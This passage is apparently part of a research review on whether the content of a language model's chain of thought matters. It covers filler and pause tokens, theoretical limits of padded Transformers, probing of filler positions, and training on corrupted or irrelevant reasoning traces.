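| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8 → 57.0 | +11.2 | 71.8 → 81.8 | +10.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 31.5 → 40.2 | +8.7 | 61.0 → 65.8 | +4.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0 → 61.7 | +10.7 | 96.0 → 97.0 | +1.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.2 → 26.2 | +3.0 | 33.2 → 30.9 | −2.3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 → 99.9 | +0.1 | 98.5 → 100.0 | +1.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5 → 32.7 | −1.8 | 70.6 → 77.9 | +7.3 |
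| Kimi K2.5 | 23.4 → 22.8 | −0.6 | 92.0 → 95.1 | +3.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.6 → 14.1 | +0.6 | 77.0 → 82.7 | +5.7 |
| GLM-4.7 | 12.4 → 12.6 | +0.2 | 31.5 → 35.8 | +4.3 |
| GLM-5 | 11.9 → 13.4 | +1.5 | 42.2 → 39.2 | −3.0 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 18.9 → 16.0 | −2.9 | 99.3 → 99.2 | −0.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0 → 9.7 | −1.3 | 69.6 → 69.2 | −0.4 |

None of the seven open-weight models clearly gained from filler on arithmetic, but four gained at least 3 points on multiplication. All seven started with low arithmetic scores, and Baherwani and colleagues think that filler helps only when a model already has some ability at the task. GPT-5.5 has almost no room to improve because it solves almost every problem immediately. Testing models at least this strong will require harder problems that they can solve only some of the time without a chain.

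Counting isn't the best filler for every model. Baherwani and colleagues also tried 17 kinds of filler on Qwen3-235B, including prime numbers, the digits of pi, colours, animals, American states and random tokens. On multiplication, the kinds that did the most harm with no examples in the prompt helped most with five or ten, and vice versa. Random numbers and the digits of pi, for instance, went from harmful to helpful. At one filler length, 13 of the 17 kinds lowered accuracy without examples, but all 17 raised it with ten.

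Baherwani and colleagues take the reversal to mean that the effect depends on the combination of the filler and the preceding text. One possible reason is that, without examples, nothing in the prompt indicates what a string of random digits is for, while ten examples repeatedly show the same string followed by a correct answer. That would explain why examples help with strange fillers, but not why the fillers that had worked best without examples became harmful with them.

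The average gains were small, at most 3 points for any combination of length and number of examples. If none of the 17 kinds of filler had any effect and the tests were independent, the probability that at least one would reach the usual 0.05 significance level by luck would be 1 − 0.95¹⁷, or about 58%. Baherwani and colleagues therefore emphasise effects that recur across settings. The gains recur more consistently for Opus 4.5 than for Qwen3-235B. Almost every kind of filler improved Opus 4.5's accuracy on both multiplication and arithmetic, and none lowered it.

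The same search on Qwen3.5-397B shows that filler can lower accuracy without affecting the model's ability to calculate. With ten examples and no filler, the model solved 90.6% of the multiplications. Fibonacci numbers raised accuracy by 1.5 points and dots by 1.4, but prime numbers lowered it by 10 points, the word "pause" by 79, and lists of fruits or animals by 90.6, to zero. After the word lists, the model abandoned the short answer format and produced long outputs. When Baherwani and colleagues mixed animal names into the Fibonacci numbers, the outputs became so long that the server timed out once the names made up a quarter of the filler.

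### Why the 30-point gain for Opus 4.6 is doubtful

The largest gain in the comparison is the least reliable. Baherwani and colleagues normally wrote "Answer:" at the start of a model's reply to stop it from reasoning in words, but the interfaces for Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 don't allow this. When a model reasoned anyway, the researchers discarded the output. They note that models reason anyway more often on harder problems, so the remaining problems are easier than the full set.

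An invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose a model without a chain correctly answers 70% of 500 easy questions and 20% of 500 hard ones, or 45% overall. Filler doesn't make the model any better at answering them, but the model now reasons in words on half of the easy questions and 90% of the hard ones. The experimenter discards those outputs, which leaves 250 easy questions and 50 hard ones. The model gets 175 of the easy questions and 10 of the hard ones right, so its measured accuracy rises by 17 points to 62%.

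Baherwani and colleagues could test Opus 4.5 both with and without the freedom to reason, which gives an idea of the size of the real effect. When it was free to reason, it did so in 61% of outputs and scored 67.4% on the rest. When they prevented it from reasoning, it scored 57% to 58%. This reduced the apparent gain over the 45.8% baseline from almost 22 points to between 11 and 13.

Opus 4.6 reasoned even more often. In one run it did so in 90.4% of outputs and scored 90.7% on the rest. In another configuration, it reasoned in 68.2% of outputs and scored 80.8%. In the first run, accuracy on the full set could be anywhere from about 9%, if the model would have got all the discarded questions wrong, to about 99%, if it would have got them all right.

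The published error margins also suggest roughly how many answers counted. For models that answered all 1,000 questions, the margins match one standard error, although the paper describes them as 95% intervals. If the other margins are also standard errors, Opus 4.6's margin of 3.1 points with filler implies that fewer than 100 arithmetic questions remained, and its margin of 2.4 points without filler implies about 400. Its 30-point gain therefore comes from comparing a few hundred questions with a much smaller and probably easier selection. GPT-5.2's 3-point gain on arithmetic has the same problem to a lesser degree, since its margin with filler implies that only about half of the questions remained.

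On multiplication, Opus 4.6's margins of error are consistent with nearly all 1,000 questions counting in both conditions. Its 7.1-point gain there is therefore probably a much better measure of filler's effect than its arithmetic result. For arithmetic, scoring only the questions with a usable answer in both conditions would at least compare the same questions, and counting every discarded output as wrong would give a lower limit.

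## What a model can and cannot compute over filler

A model can process the question in parallel at all the filler positions and use the results at the position that produces the answer. But adding filler doesn't increase the number of steps it can do in sequence. A model with 60 layers can build on earlier results about 60 times, whether it gets 10 dots or 10,000.

Filler suits some problems much better than others. To find out whether any two of 20 numbers add up to 100, a model could use a separate dot for each of the 190 pairs and check them all in the same layer. But if it has to carry out 200 instructions, each of which acts on the result of the one before, extra dots offer no obvious way to start instruction 150 before finishing instruction 149. The baker's problem also has dependent steps, but only three, and a deep network has enough layers to do three steps in one pass.

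### Teaching a small model to use dots

Pfau and colleagues tested the idea with a harder version of the pair search, called 3SUM. The model gets a list of entries made of digits and has to decide whether any three of them add up to zero in every digit, ignoring carries. For example, 25, 41 and 44 count because both columns add up to 10, which leaves a 0. A list of 12 entries has 220 possible triples but only 66 pairs. At each dot, the model can add one pair in one layer and look for a matching third entry in the next. At the answer position, it then only has to check whether there was a match at any dot.

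A small Llama model with four layers and 34 million parameters was trained from scratch on 10 million examples. On lists of 12 entries, the version with dots got 100% right, while the version without them got 66%, close to guessing, despite training for five times as long. On lists of six, both versions learned the task.

Pfau and colleagues tested whether a trained model did useful computation over the dots by freezing the model and retraining only its last attention layer to answer from fewer dots. Accuracy rose with the number of dots and reached 98% with 60% of them. On an easier version of the task, which models can solve without dots, 2% of the dots were enough for a perfect score. The need for more dots on the harder task therefore didn't come from the retrained layer alone.

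The other task, 2SUM-Transform, is to count the pairs that add up to zero after all the digits have been shifted. The input doesn't show how they were shifted until the end, so the model can't do the sums while it first reads the list. The best of five runs scored 78.7% without a chain, 93.6% with filler and 95.1% with a chain, so filler retained 0.91 of the chain's gain. But the filler consisted of the shifted numbers with dots between them, so this result is better evidence about repeating the question than about empty filler.

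The model learned to use the dots only with a particular training mix, in which half of the 3SUM examples contained dots and the other half contained written chains listing the pair sums. None of these sums depends on another, so a model can compute them in parallel across the dots. When Pfau and colleagues trained on dots alone, accuracy stayed at about 71% on lists of 14, no better than without dots. They also tried written chains in which later steps depended on earlier results, as steps usually do in human reasoning. With these chains, the model failed to benefit from the dots in eight of nine runs.

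Pfau and colleagues therefore thought that language models of the time were unlikely to benefit from filler, and left open whether models could learn to do so from ordinary text. The gains in recent Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek models suggest that models do learn this from some part of modern training, but it isn't clear which part. Baherwani and colleagues tried to train Qwen3-235B to benefit from filler, using reinforcement learning on multiplication and arithmetic. The model came to use certain fillers, such as colours and fruits, much more than others, but they gave it no lasting advantage over answering immediately.

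Researchers can also include filler in pretraining, as Goyal and colleagues did with special pause tokens in *Think Before You Speak* (2023). *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers* (London and Kanade, 2025) reports that the resulting model used up to 50 pause tokens before responding and improved on several benchmarks, including GSM8K. According to Brauer and colleagues, adding pause tokens only during fine-tuning gave mixed results.

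### What researchers have proved about padding

Theorists call filler "padding" and describe its power by comparing Transformers with circuits. The most important class here is TC⁰, the set of problems that circuits can solve with a fixed number of layers and a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the input length. The gates compute AND, OR and NOT, and can also check whether most of their inputs are on. Such circuits can add long lists of numbers, multiply and sort. Most complexity theorists believe, but have not proved, that these circuits can't evaluate every long logical formula or always tell whether two points in a network are connected.

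Pfau and colleagues explained that filler can't take a Transformer beyond TC⁰ because any reasonable number of dots makes the equivalent circuit wider but no deeper. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding*, proved that with enough padding, a slightly idealised Transformer of fixed depth can solve every problem in TC⁰. In their construction, each padding token stands for one way of choosing the positions that a problem refers to. 3SUM involves three entries at once, so a list of n entries would need about n³ tokens. The method of adding up pairs needs only about n².

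London and Kanade construct a Transformer that simulates a circuit, with a pause token for every gate and every connection and two Transformer layers for each layer of gates. They also prove that Transformers that store numbers with a fixed number of bits can solve strictly more problems with pause tokens than without them, at least when the weights can be chosen separately for each input length. In an experiment, their two-layer models learned to tell whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones when they had pause tokens, but seemed unable to learn it without them.

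*Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) found that the theoretical results for padding mostly hold when details of the model vary, although results about Transformers often depend on such details. The type of attention and the width of the network have little effect, as long as each position can store enough bits to identify its place in the sequence. Numerical precision and depth do affect the results. Running the same layers repeatedly, with more repetitions for longer inputs, adds depth that padding does not provide. Under standard conjectures, this lets a padded Transformer solve problems outside TC⁰.

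A written chain of thought lets a Transformer solve more problems than filler does. London and Kanade cite proofs that a Transformer with a chain of polynomial length in the size of the input can solve every problem in P, the class of problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

These proofs establish that suitable weights exist, but Pfau and colleagues' failed training runs show that training may not find them. The amount of padding is also unrealistic for long inputs. With n² padding, a 1,000-token input needs a million filler tokens, while experiments on language models have mostly used a few hundred. Classes like TC⁰ describe how difficulty grows with input length, so they set no limit on what a large model can do with one short question.

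### Finding intermediate results above the dots

Brauer and colleagues looked for hidden computation in DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2, whose accuracy on small systems of equations had roughly doubled with filler. They also used a task that requires two facts, such as adding the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. On this task, filler raised Kimi K2's accuracy from 27.3% to 35.6% but DeepSeek V3's only from 21.1% to 24.1%. For DeepSeek V3, counting filler corrected wrong answers on 135 of the 1,500 questions but also made some right answers wrong.

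The filler changes where the answer position gets its information. At layer 40 of DeepSeek V3, 15.8% of that position's attention went to the question without filler. With filler in between, that share fell to 3% or 4%, and the filler received 13% with 10 dots and 18% with 100.

Brauer and colleagues used the logit lens to find out what the filler positions contain. This method takes the internal state at some layer and position and applies the model's final step, which normally turns the last layer's output into probabilities for the next token. The most probable token roughly indicates what the state represents. On the questions about two facts, the first atomic number appeared at the first few dots and the second at later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, the two numbers still appeared but the sum was missing, so the model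 had evidently recalled the facts but failed to add them.

Brauer and colleagues also tried to recover these numbers without knowing them in advance. Their software gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the 50 strongest tokens from all the filler positions, but not the question. Across the four tasks and both models, the best judge's top two guesses included the intermediate results in 82% to 94% of correctly answered cases. But for DeepSeek V3 on questions about two facts, the rate fell from 82% to 36% when the list contained only numbers, because Sonnet could no longer use words such as the names of elements to pick the right ones. On the equations, which offer no such clues, Sonnet did no better than taking the two strongest numbers, though that already gave the right value 82% of the time.

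A number can be present in the network without affecting the answer, so Brauer and colleagues also moved stored states between questions. Suppose the model is adding 93 to Mozart's age at death (35 + 93 = 128). The experimenter replaces the stored states above the dots with those from the same question about Schubert, who died at 31. If the model uses the age stored there, the answer 124 (31 + 93) should become more likely.

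This happened on 500 pairs of this type. With 100 dots, the other question's answer rose from about 96th to 11th place in DeepSeek V3's ranking, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases. On the equations, it rose from 236th to 15th place. The model changed its answer in 35% of the equation cases but gave the other question's answer in only 6%, so most of the changes were just damage. For questions about two facts, moving only the states at the 12 positions where the first number was easiest to detect had 93% of the effect of moving all the filler states, while moving the other 41 had little effect.

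This is strong evidence that DeepSeek V3 uses filler positions to work on the question. When the model wrote out its reasoning on the equations, each intermediate value appeared in its internal states just before the model wrote it down. With dots, the values appeared in the same order of layers as when the model answered immediately, but spread over more positions. Brauer and colleagues consider this closer to an ordinary single pass than to a step-by-step derivation, but note that they compared the patterns by eye and on one task.

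The equations Brauer and colleagues used are consistent with the limit on depth. They have several dependent steps, but the number is small and fixed, so all of them fit into 60 layers. The extra positions may just make each step more reliable. Brauer and colleagues did not test goals or plans, which are harder to detect than a number or the name of a city.

### A gain when the filler can't read the question

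Baherwani and colleagues found a case where filler helps in some other way. They gave Qwen3-235B four-digit multiplications without solved examples and blocked the filler positions from attending to anything before the filler, so the hidden states at those positions contained no information about the numbers to be multiplied.

| Condition | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| No filler | 57.3 |
| Counting filler | 60.9 |
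| Counting filler that can't attend to any earlier text | 60.7 |

Almost the whole gain remained with the block in place. The gain is small for a sample of 1,000 questions, but the log-probability rose by a similar amount with the block (0.64) and without it (0.63). In another set of runs with a lower baseline of 41.8%, accuracy was 47.2% with normal filler and 48.8% with blocked filler. The gain also remained under the block with ten solved examples and random numbers as filler. At least some of this model's gain therefore does not come from computation about the problem. Baherwani and colleagues suggest that the filler may change how the model distributes its attention, or shift the positions of later tokens in a helpful way.

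Like blocked filler, filler placed before the question can't attend to the question, and Claude Opus 4.5 gained almost nothing from it. But this placement also leaves no gap between the question and the answer. Blocked filler keeps the gap, so it is the better control for anyone with access to a model's internals. The two results come from different models, so they don't contradict each other.

Qwen3-235B may also use filler differently on other tasks. When it counted the variables in a piece of code, a list of animals helped it much more than Fibonacci numbers did. Simple classifiers trained on the model's internal states at the animal words predicted the correct count with up to 70% accuracy, compared with 55% for Fibonacci numbers at the same layer and 56% without filler. Those states therefore contain information about the question, but Baherwani and colleagues point out that the model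 may not use it.

An obvious next experiment is to apply the same block to DeepSeek V3 on Brauer and colleagues' tasks. If the much larger gains on those tasks disappear, they depend on the filler positions attending to the question. Until someone runs this experiment, a rise in accuracy with filler is evidence that the extra positions matter, but not that the model reasons at them.

### The ceiling of a task

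Filler can't replace a chain if the task needs more steps in sequence than one pass allows. He, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Ceiling of a Task*, turn this into a limit on accuracy. They call a circuit shallow if its number of layers doesn't grow with the input. The ceiling of a task is the best accuracy that any shallow circuit can reach:

ceiling = sup P[C(x) = y(x)],

where x is a random input of length n, y(x) is the right answer, and sup means the upper limit over all circuits C of a chosen depth and a chosen rate of growth in size. The depth and growth rate have to stay fixed as n increases. Otherwise, for any one length, a huge circuit could simply store all the answers.

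The necessity theorem of He and colleagues applies when an experimenter replaces a chain with text that doesn't depend on the chain's content, such as dots, random tokens or a copy of the question. For long enough inputs, accuracy with the replacement text can't exceed the task's ceiling. If a model scores 95% with its chain on such inputs and the ceiling is 40%, its accuracy must fall by at least 55 percentage points.

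The experimenter has discarded any chain the model wrote, so the answer depends only on the question and the filler. Producing the filler and running the model once over both takes a fixed number of layers. The whole procedure is therefore a shallow circuit, which by definition cannot beat the ceiling. This argument holds regardless of training, and it also covers models that run their layers several times per token, as long as that number is fixed.

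To test the theorem, He and colleagues needed a task with a known ceiling. They chose multiplying elements of a group in order, which is easiest to picture as rearranging objects. Take five objects in a row, ABCDE, and two moves. Move *p* shifts the first three objects one place to the right, with the third going to the front. Move *q* does the same to the last three, with the fifth going to third place. Multiplying moves means carrying them out one after another:

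- *p*, then *q*, then *p*: ABCDE → CABDE → CAEBD → ECABD
- *q*, then *p*: ABCDE → ABECD → EABCD

Doing move *p* and then move *q* gives CAEBD, but the opposite order gives EABCD, so counting how often each move occurs isn't enough to determine the final arrangement. A model with a chain of thought can write down the arrangement after each move, so each step is a simple lookup.

A model without a chain could combine the moves in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on. This takes three rounds for 8 moves and seven for 128, so a long enough sequence needs more rounds than a fixed number of layers can perform. The moves *p* and *q* belong to A₅, the group of 60 rearrangements of five objects that an even number of swaps can produce. If TC⁰ is smaller than the related class NC¹, as most theorists believe, no shallow circuit can do noticeably better on long products in A₅ than guessing,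 with an accuracy of 1/60, or 1.7%. That conjecture was still unproved when He and colleagues published in September 2026.

Other groups are easier. In ℤ₆₀, multiplying means adding numbers and starting again from 0 at 60, like minutes on a clock. The order doesn't matter and a shallow circuit can compute the sum, so the ceiling is 100%. Order matters in A₄ × ℤ₅, but a more complicated shallow method exists, so the ceiling is also 100%.

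Small Transformers trained to write the running product solved the A₅ task perfectly at every length up to 128. When He and colleagues replaced the chain with filler, random tokens or a fixed template, accuracy fell to chance (1.5% to 1.9%). After reinforcement learning, models that scored 71% to 80% with their chains still fell to chance without them.

Networks trained to answer without a chain could follow about 8 moves with two layers, about 30 with four, and about 110 with eight. Accuracy on the full product collapsed when the product was much longer than the limit for that depth.

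### Why a collapse doesn't prove that a task needs a chain

The theorem gives an upper limit on accuracy with filler but doesn't guarantee that a model will reach it. In many cases in He and colleagues' results, models stay far below the limit. Their small models trained with chains fell to chance with filler on every group, including ℤ₆₀, where the limit is 100%. Models of the same type trained without chains solved ℤ₆₀ perfectly at length 128. The models trained with chains had learned to depend on a chain that the task doesn't require.

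The same happened with larger models. He and colleagues described the group problems in words to Qwen3 models, let them reason for up to 2,048 tokens, and then replaced the reasoning with the same number of filler tokens. These are the results for Qwen3-32B:

| Group | Ceiling for long inputs (%) | 4 moves, chain → filler (%) | 8 moves, chain → filler (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A₅ | 1.7 | 62 → 1 | 29 → 1 |
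| A₄ × ℤ₅ | 100 | 65 → 3 | 24 → 1 |
| ℤ₆₀ | 100 | 60 → 1 | 14 → 1 |

One cannot tell from the filler results alone which of these tasks needs a chain. He et al. had expected almost no loss on the two groups with a 100% ceiling, and they acknowledge that this was wrong. The ceiling doesn't explain even the collapse on A₅ at these lengths, because a two-layer network can learn to follow eight moves, and Qwen3-32B is far deeper. The model probably never learned to do such a calculation in one pass from a table in the prompt.

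When a model counts marked items in a text, its accuracy with filler can fall sharply as length increases. A shallow circuit can count, so the task doesn't strictly require a chain. At a length setting of 4, Qwen3-32B scored 99% with its chain and 97% with filler. At 16, it still scored 97% with the chain, but only 17% with filler.

He and colleagues then tested Qwen3-32B and three smaller models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on ordinary mathematics problems. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, replacing the chain with filler lowered accuracy by 52 to 60 points, to between 13% and 33%. They tested only Qwen3-32B on AIME, where filler lowered its accuracy by 82 points on the 2024 problems and 69 points on the 2025 problems.

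These losses show that the models rely heavily on their chains. Nobody knows how much of the loss is unavoidable, because the ceilings of these benchmarks are unknown and it isn't even clear how to define them. A ceiling describes what happens as inputs grow, but a benchmark is a fixed set of problems, and a large enough circuit could store all 500 answers. A model with different training might solve many more of the problems in one pass.

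He and colleagues also provide a test of filler uplift in 19 usable checkpoints of Qwen3 models after further reinforcement learning. Every checkpoint was less accurate on MATH-500 with filler than with an empty chain, by 0.6 to 8.6 points. For example, a 14-billion-parameter checkpoint scored 87.4% with its chain, 34.0% with an empty one and 31.6% with filler, which gives a retained share of −0.04. This is weaker evidence than 19 separate models would provide, because many of the checkpoints come from the same training runs, and the prompts contained no examples of how to use filler. But extra positions clearly couldn't replace the reasoning in these models.

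High accuracy with filler is easier to interpret than a sharp drop. A model that still answers correctly didn't need the content of its chain for those questions, whereas a failure means either that the task needs a chain or that the model hasn't learned to do without one.

### Shuffled sentences and shuffled tokens

He and colleagues also kept the text of the chain but changed its order. Shuffling the sentences changed accuracy by at most 4.5 points for any model and benchmark. Shuffling the tokens lowered accuracy about as much as removing the chain did, to 0% on AIME and 33% on MATH-500 for Qwen3-32B.

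It would be a mistake to conclude from the first result that the order of reasoning doesn't matter. The model had already finished reasoning when the experimenters shuffled its sentences, and the sentence that states the answer was still intact. The model only had to find it. A test where they kept just the beginning of each chain points the same way. These are the results for Qwen3-32B on the 2024 AIME problems:

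| Part of the chain kept | Correct answers (%) | Chains in which the kept part contains the answer (%) |
|---|---|---|
| First 25% | 13.3 | 15.8 |
| First 50% | 33.3 | 38.3 |
| First 75% | 60.0 | 68.3 |

Accuracy closely tracks whether the answer is available. As with Garcia's corrupted chains, a shuffling test can show something about the rest of the reasoning only if it includes a version without the answer statement.

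The failure after shuffling tokens is harder to explain. The correct answer still appeared in 33% to 45% of the shuffled chains, but without a sentence around it, the answer was hard for the model to tell apart from other numbers. He and colleagues argue that putting the tokens back in order would take more sequential steps than the final pass allows. They may be right, but the experiment doesn't establish it, because the model may simply be bad at reading scrambled text. Small models trained on chains that repeated the answer many times still found it after a token shuffle, with 69% to 100% accuracy.

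He and colleagues prove that two models can write identical chains but react in opposite ways when the tokens are shuffled. One of their hand-built models picks the most frequent token and keeps its perfect score, while the other rejects any chain in an unusual order and falls to chance. A lower score after shuffling is therefore evidence about how a model reads a chain, and doesn't show that the shuffled text lacks the answer.

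They apply the same reasoning to paraphrases, assuming that rewording preserves all the information. But a paraphrase control is meant to test that assumption. If the original wording contained a code, the paraphraser may have destroyed information that the model needed, and the loss would be evidence about the chain after all.

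## Teaching a model with wrong or unrelated reasoning

In another version of the control, the model learns from altered reasoning, placed in worked examples in the prompt or in training data, and then writes its own chain for a new question. Roger's training on paraphrases also worked this way, but the paraphrases were meant to keep the meaning intact. The experiments in this section damage the meaning or replace the reasoning with text about a different problem.

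Teaching a model with faulty reasoning tests which features of reasoning text it needs in order to learn, whereas editing a chain that it is about to answer from tests what a trained model uses. Suppose a prompt contains the baker's problem with the nonsensical solution "6 + 14 = 20, 36 − 20 = 16, 16 − 4 = 12, so 12 bags." A model that already knows arithmetic may learn only that it should work in steps, and then solve the next problem correctly. That would show that it didn't need a valid example, but it might still need valid steps in its own chain.

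Trained models can depend heavily on the content of their chains. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) describes a test of four Qwen3 models on questions they had answered correctly from a set of passages. The experimenters replaced the right answer in each chain with the title of an irrelevant passage. Between 40% and 64% of the answers became wrong, even though the models could still read the passages. That was 38 to 63 percentage points more than after paraphrasing alone.

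### Wrong examples in a prompt

*Text and Patterns* (Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh, 2022) divided worked examples into symbols (such as numbers and names), patterns (such as equations) and the surrounding text, and changed one part at a time. The main model was PaLM-62B, a smaller version of Google's PaLM. The table shows its accuracy in percent on grade-school math, judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible, working out dates, and sorting numbers.

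| Reasoning in the examples | GSM8K | Sports | Dates | Sorting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10.1 | 71.1 | 31.6 | 46.0 |
| Normal | 27.4 | 93.7 | 45.2 | 60.6 |
| Placeholders instead of symbols | 25.7 | 92.1 | 37.4 | 61.8 |
| Wrong patterns, such as 5 + 3 = 7 | 24.4 | 46.0 | 44.8 | 64.8 |
| Patterns without text | 10.0 | 74.1 | 33.5 | 46.0 |

Examples with false equations kept 83% of the gain on GSM8K, while examples with correct equations but no words kept none of it. Madaan and Yazdanbakhsh concluded that the steps in an example mainly show the model what kind of symbols to write and may do little to teach it how to solve the task.

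The sports result doesn't fit that conclusion well. In that task, a sentence is plausible if the athlete and the activity belong to the same sport. When the examples named the wrong sport, accuracy fell to 46%, slightly worse than guessing. A likely reason is that this error contradicts the rule the examples are supposed to teach, whereas a model can still add correctly after seeing a false sum.

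Wang, Min and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, objected that most of these changes left the reasoning correct, because the question had changed to match. So they wrote invalid solutions by hand. In one example, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The invalid solution subtracts 32 from 42, adds 35 to get 45, and subtracts an unexplained 6 to reach the correct answer, 39. Seven of the eight arithmetic examples still ended with the right answer.

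They also tried examples with the steps out of order and examples with reasoning about a different problem. These are the GSM8K results for two OpenAI models and Google's Flan-PaLM:

| Reasoning in the examples | text-davinci-002 (%) | text-davinci-003 (%) | Flan-PaLM (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.4 | 15.2 | 21.8 |
| Valid | 48.5 | 54.5 | 63.8 |
| Invalid | 39.5 | 51.5 | 64.4 |
| Out of order | 23.1 | 31.0 | 64.2 |
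| About a different problem | 11.0 | 16.2 | 64.5 |

Wang and colleagues report that models prompted with invalid reasoning keep more than 80–90% of their performance. That figure includes the accuracy the model has without any reasoning. text-davinci-002 scores 15.4% without reasoning, 48.5% with valid examples and 39.5% with invalid ones, so the invalid examples keep (39.5 − 15.4) / (48.5 − 15.4), or 73%, of the gain. The loss is very unlikely to be chance. Of the 196 questions that the model got right with only one of the two prompts, it got 134 right with the valid examples and 62 with the invalid ones.

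The chains that the model itself wrote matter more for interpreting this result. After seeing invalid examples, text-davinci-002 still wrote valid reasoning almost every time it answered correctly. After seeing examples about a different problem, it wrote irrelevant reasoning in 15 of the 20 chains Wang and colleagues inspected, and it did worse than with no reasoning. Accuracy therefore depended on whether the examples disrupted the model's own reasoning, which is what we would expect if the model uses the content of its chain.

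None of the changes affected Flan-PaLM much. Its developers had already trained it on chains of thought for arithmetic and factual questions, so it had little left to learn from a prompt. Wang and colleagues conclude that examples mostly bring out skills from earlier training and set a format for the output. They add that a model that ignores invalid examples has, in a sense, failed to follow its prompt.

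Newer reasoning models can follow examples too readily. *From Harm to Help* (2025) describes a model that copied steps from a correct example because both problems mentioned the digits 1 to 8. The example was about making the difference between two numbers small, but the question was about divisibility by 22. Valid reasoning in a prompt can therefore do harm if it leads the model to write the wrong steps.

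### Damaged training data

Training changes a model's weights, so it could teach bad reasoning more thoroughly than a prompt. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 long chains from the reasoning model QwQ-32B-Preview, then repeated the training with damaged versions of the chains. The table gives average accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks and the fraction of the training gain that remained. This fraction is calculated like the retained share, but the baseline is the model before this training.

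| Chains used for training | Average accuracy (%) | Share of the gain kept |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.2 | 0 |
| Correct chains | 66.3 | 1 |
| Chains that reach wrong answers | 63.1 | 0.74 |
| Words such as "wait" removed | 63.0 | 0.73 |
| 70% of digits random | 62.0 | 0.64 |
| All digits random | 2.7 | −4.3 |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1 | 0.16 |
| All steps deleted, final solution kept | 49.5 | −0.39 |
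| All steps replaced with steps from other problems | 44.5 | −0.80 |

Li and colleagues conclude that the structure of a chain is critical and that the content of individual steps has minimal impact. But the content changes they describe as mild removed between about a quarter and just over a third of the gain. The size of these losses is uncertain because AIME 2024 has only 30 problems but counts as much in the average as each other benchmark. Training on chains with wrong answers lowered the average by 3.2 points, and three AIME problems accounted for 2.5 of them.

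A chain with a wrong answer may also consist mostly of good steps. Chains with random digits still contain plenty of correct content to learn from, even when 70% of the digits are replaced. One in ten random replacements is correct by chance, so the right digit appears 37% of the time and each wrong digit only 7%. A model that learned these frequencies would still give the right digit the highest probability. When all the digits are random, each appears 10% of the time, so the right one is no more common than the others. That would explain why accuracy was 62% with 70% of the digits replaced and almost zero with all of them replaced.

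The changes to structure also change the meaning. A step from a geometry problem makes no sense in a combinatorics problem, nor does a correction that comes before the mistake. After training on shuffled steps, the model began more than 92% of its responses with a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider. It had learned to write steps that didn't follow from one another, and its accuracy was only about 2 points higher than before training. These results are good evidence that a model needs connected reasoning to learn from, but they don't separate the effect of structure from the effect of meaning.

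Wrong steps hurt a smaller model's accuracy much more. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, trained OLMo-2-1B, an open model with one billion parameters, on GSM8K solutions with realistic mistakes, such as replacing a division with a multiplication and carrying the wrong result through to the end. As the share of damaged examples rose from zero to 100%, accuracy fell from 43.6% to 13.8%, counting a question as correct if at least one of two attempts succeeded. Some of this fall came from wrong answers in the training data rather than wrong reasoning. Accuracy fell most when correct steps were paired with a wrong final answer, and least when wrong steps were paired with a correct one.

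Misra and colleagues then gave every model reinforcement learning on undamaged GSM8K problems, which brought accuracy back to about 60% regardless of how flawed the earlier training had been. After just eight short examples with false sums, such as 655 + 115 = 26, reinforcement learning brought the model to 69.3%, compared with 35.0% without any examples. They suggest that examples teach the form of reasoning, meaning the layout of an answer, and that reinforcement learning teaches the reasoning itself by rewarding correct answers. Li and colleagues use "structure" differently, to mean the logical connections between steps.

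### Mazes with the wrong search record

The strongest evidence that the meaning of the reasoning can be unnecessary comes from models trained to solve mazes. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained Transformers with about 380 million parameters from scratch to find a path through a 30 × 30 grid of cells. Each training example contained a record of a search by A*, a standard algorithm for finding short paths, followed by the path. The record listed the cells A* added to its candidates and the cells it had finished with, along with their costs. In a swapped version of the data, each maze had the record from a different maze but kept its own correct path.

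They trained on 500,000 mazes made with Wilson's algorithm and tested on new mazes of that type and others. Depth-first mazes have long corridors, and drunkard's-walk mazes look like caves and contain loops. The table also includes a later test in which they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a language model with ordinary pretraining, on 50,000 mazes with the search records written in English.

| Model and training data | Wilson mazes (%) | Depth-first mazes (%) | Drunkard's-walk mazes (%) |
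|---|---|---|---|
| Small model, paths only | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Small model, correct records | 79.9 | 54.0 | 0.0 |
| Small model, swapped records | 83.3 | 52.6 | 11.7 |
| Qwen3-8B, paths only | 99.7 | 78.2 | 61.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, correct records | 100.0 | 99.3 | 53.4 |
| Qwen3-8B, swapped records | 98.0 | 76.6 | 38.1 |

The small model did about as well on Wilson mazes when trained on swapped, irrelevant records as when trained on correct ones, and far better than when trained on paths alone. After training on the swapped records, it never wrote a record that was a valid search of the maze it was given. Reinforcement learning raised its accuracy on Wilson mazes to 99.5%, compared with 89.6% for the model trained on correct records, but its records remained invalid.

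An irrelevant record might help in the same way as the filler in the previous section, by giving the model thousands of extra positions at which to work on the maze. Training another copy with dots of the same length would test this. A second test is to replace the trained model's record with a different irrelevant one just before the model gives the path. If the path stays the same, the trained model doesn't rely on the record's content.

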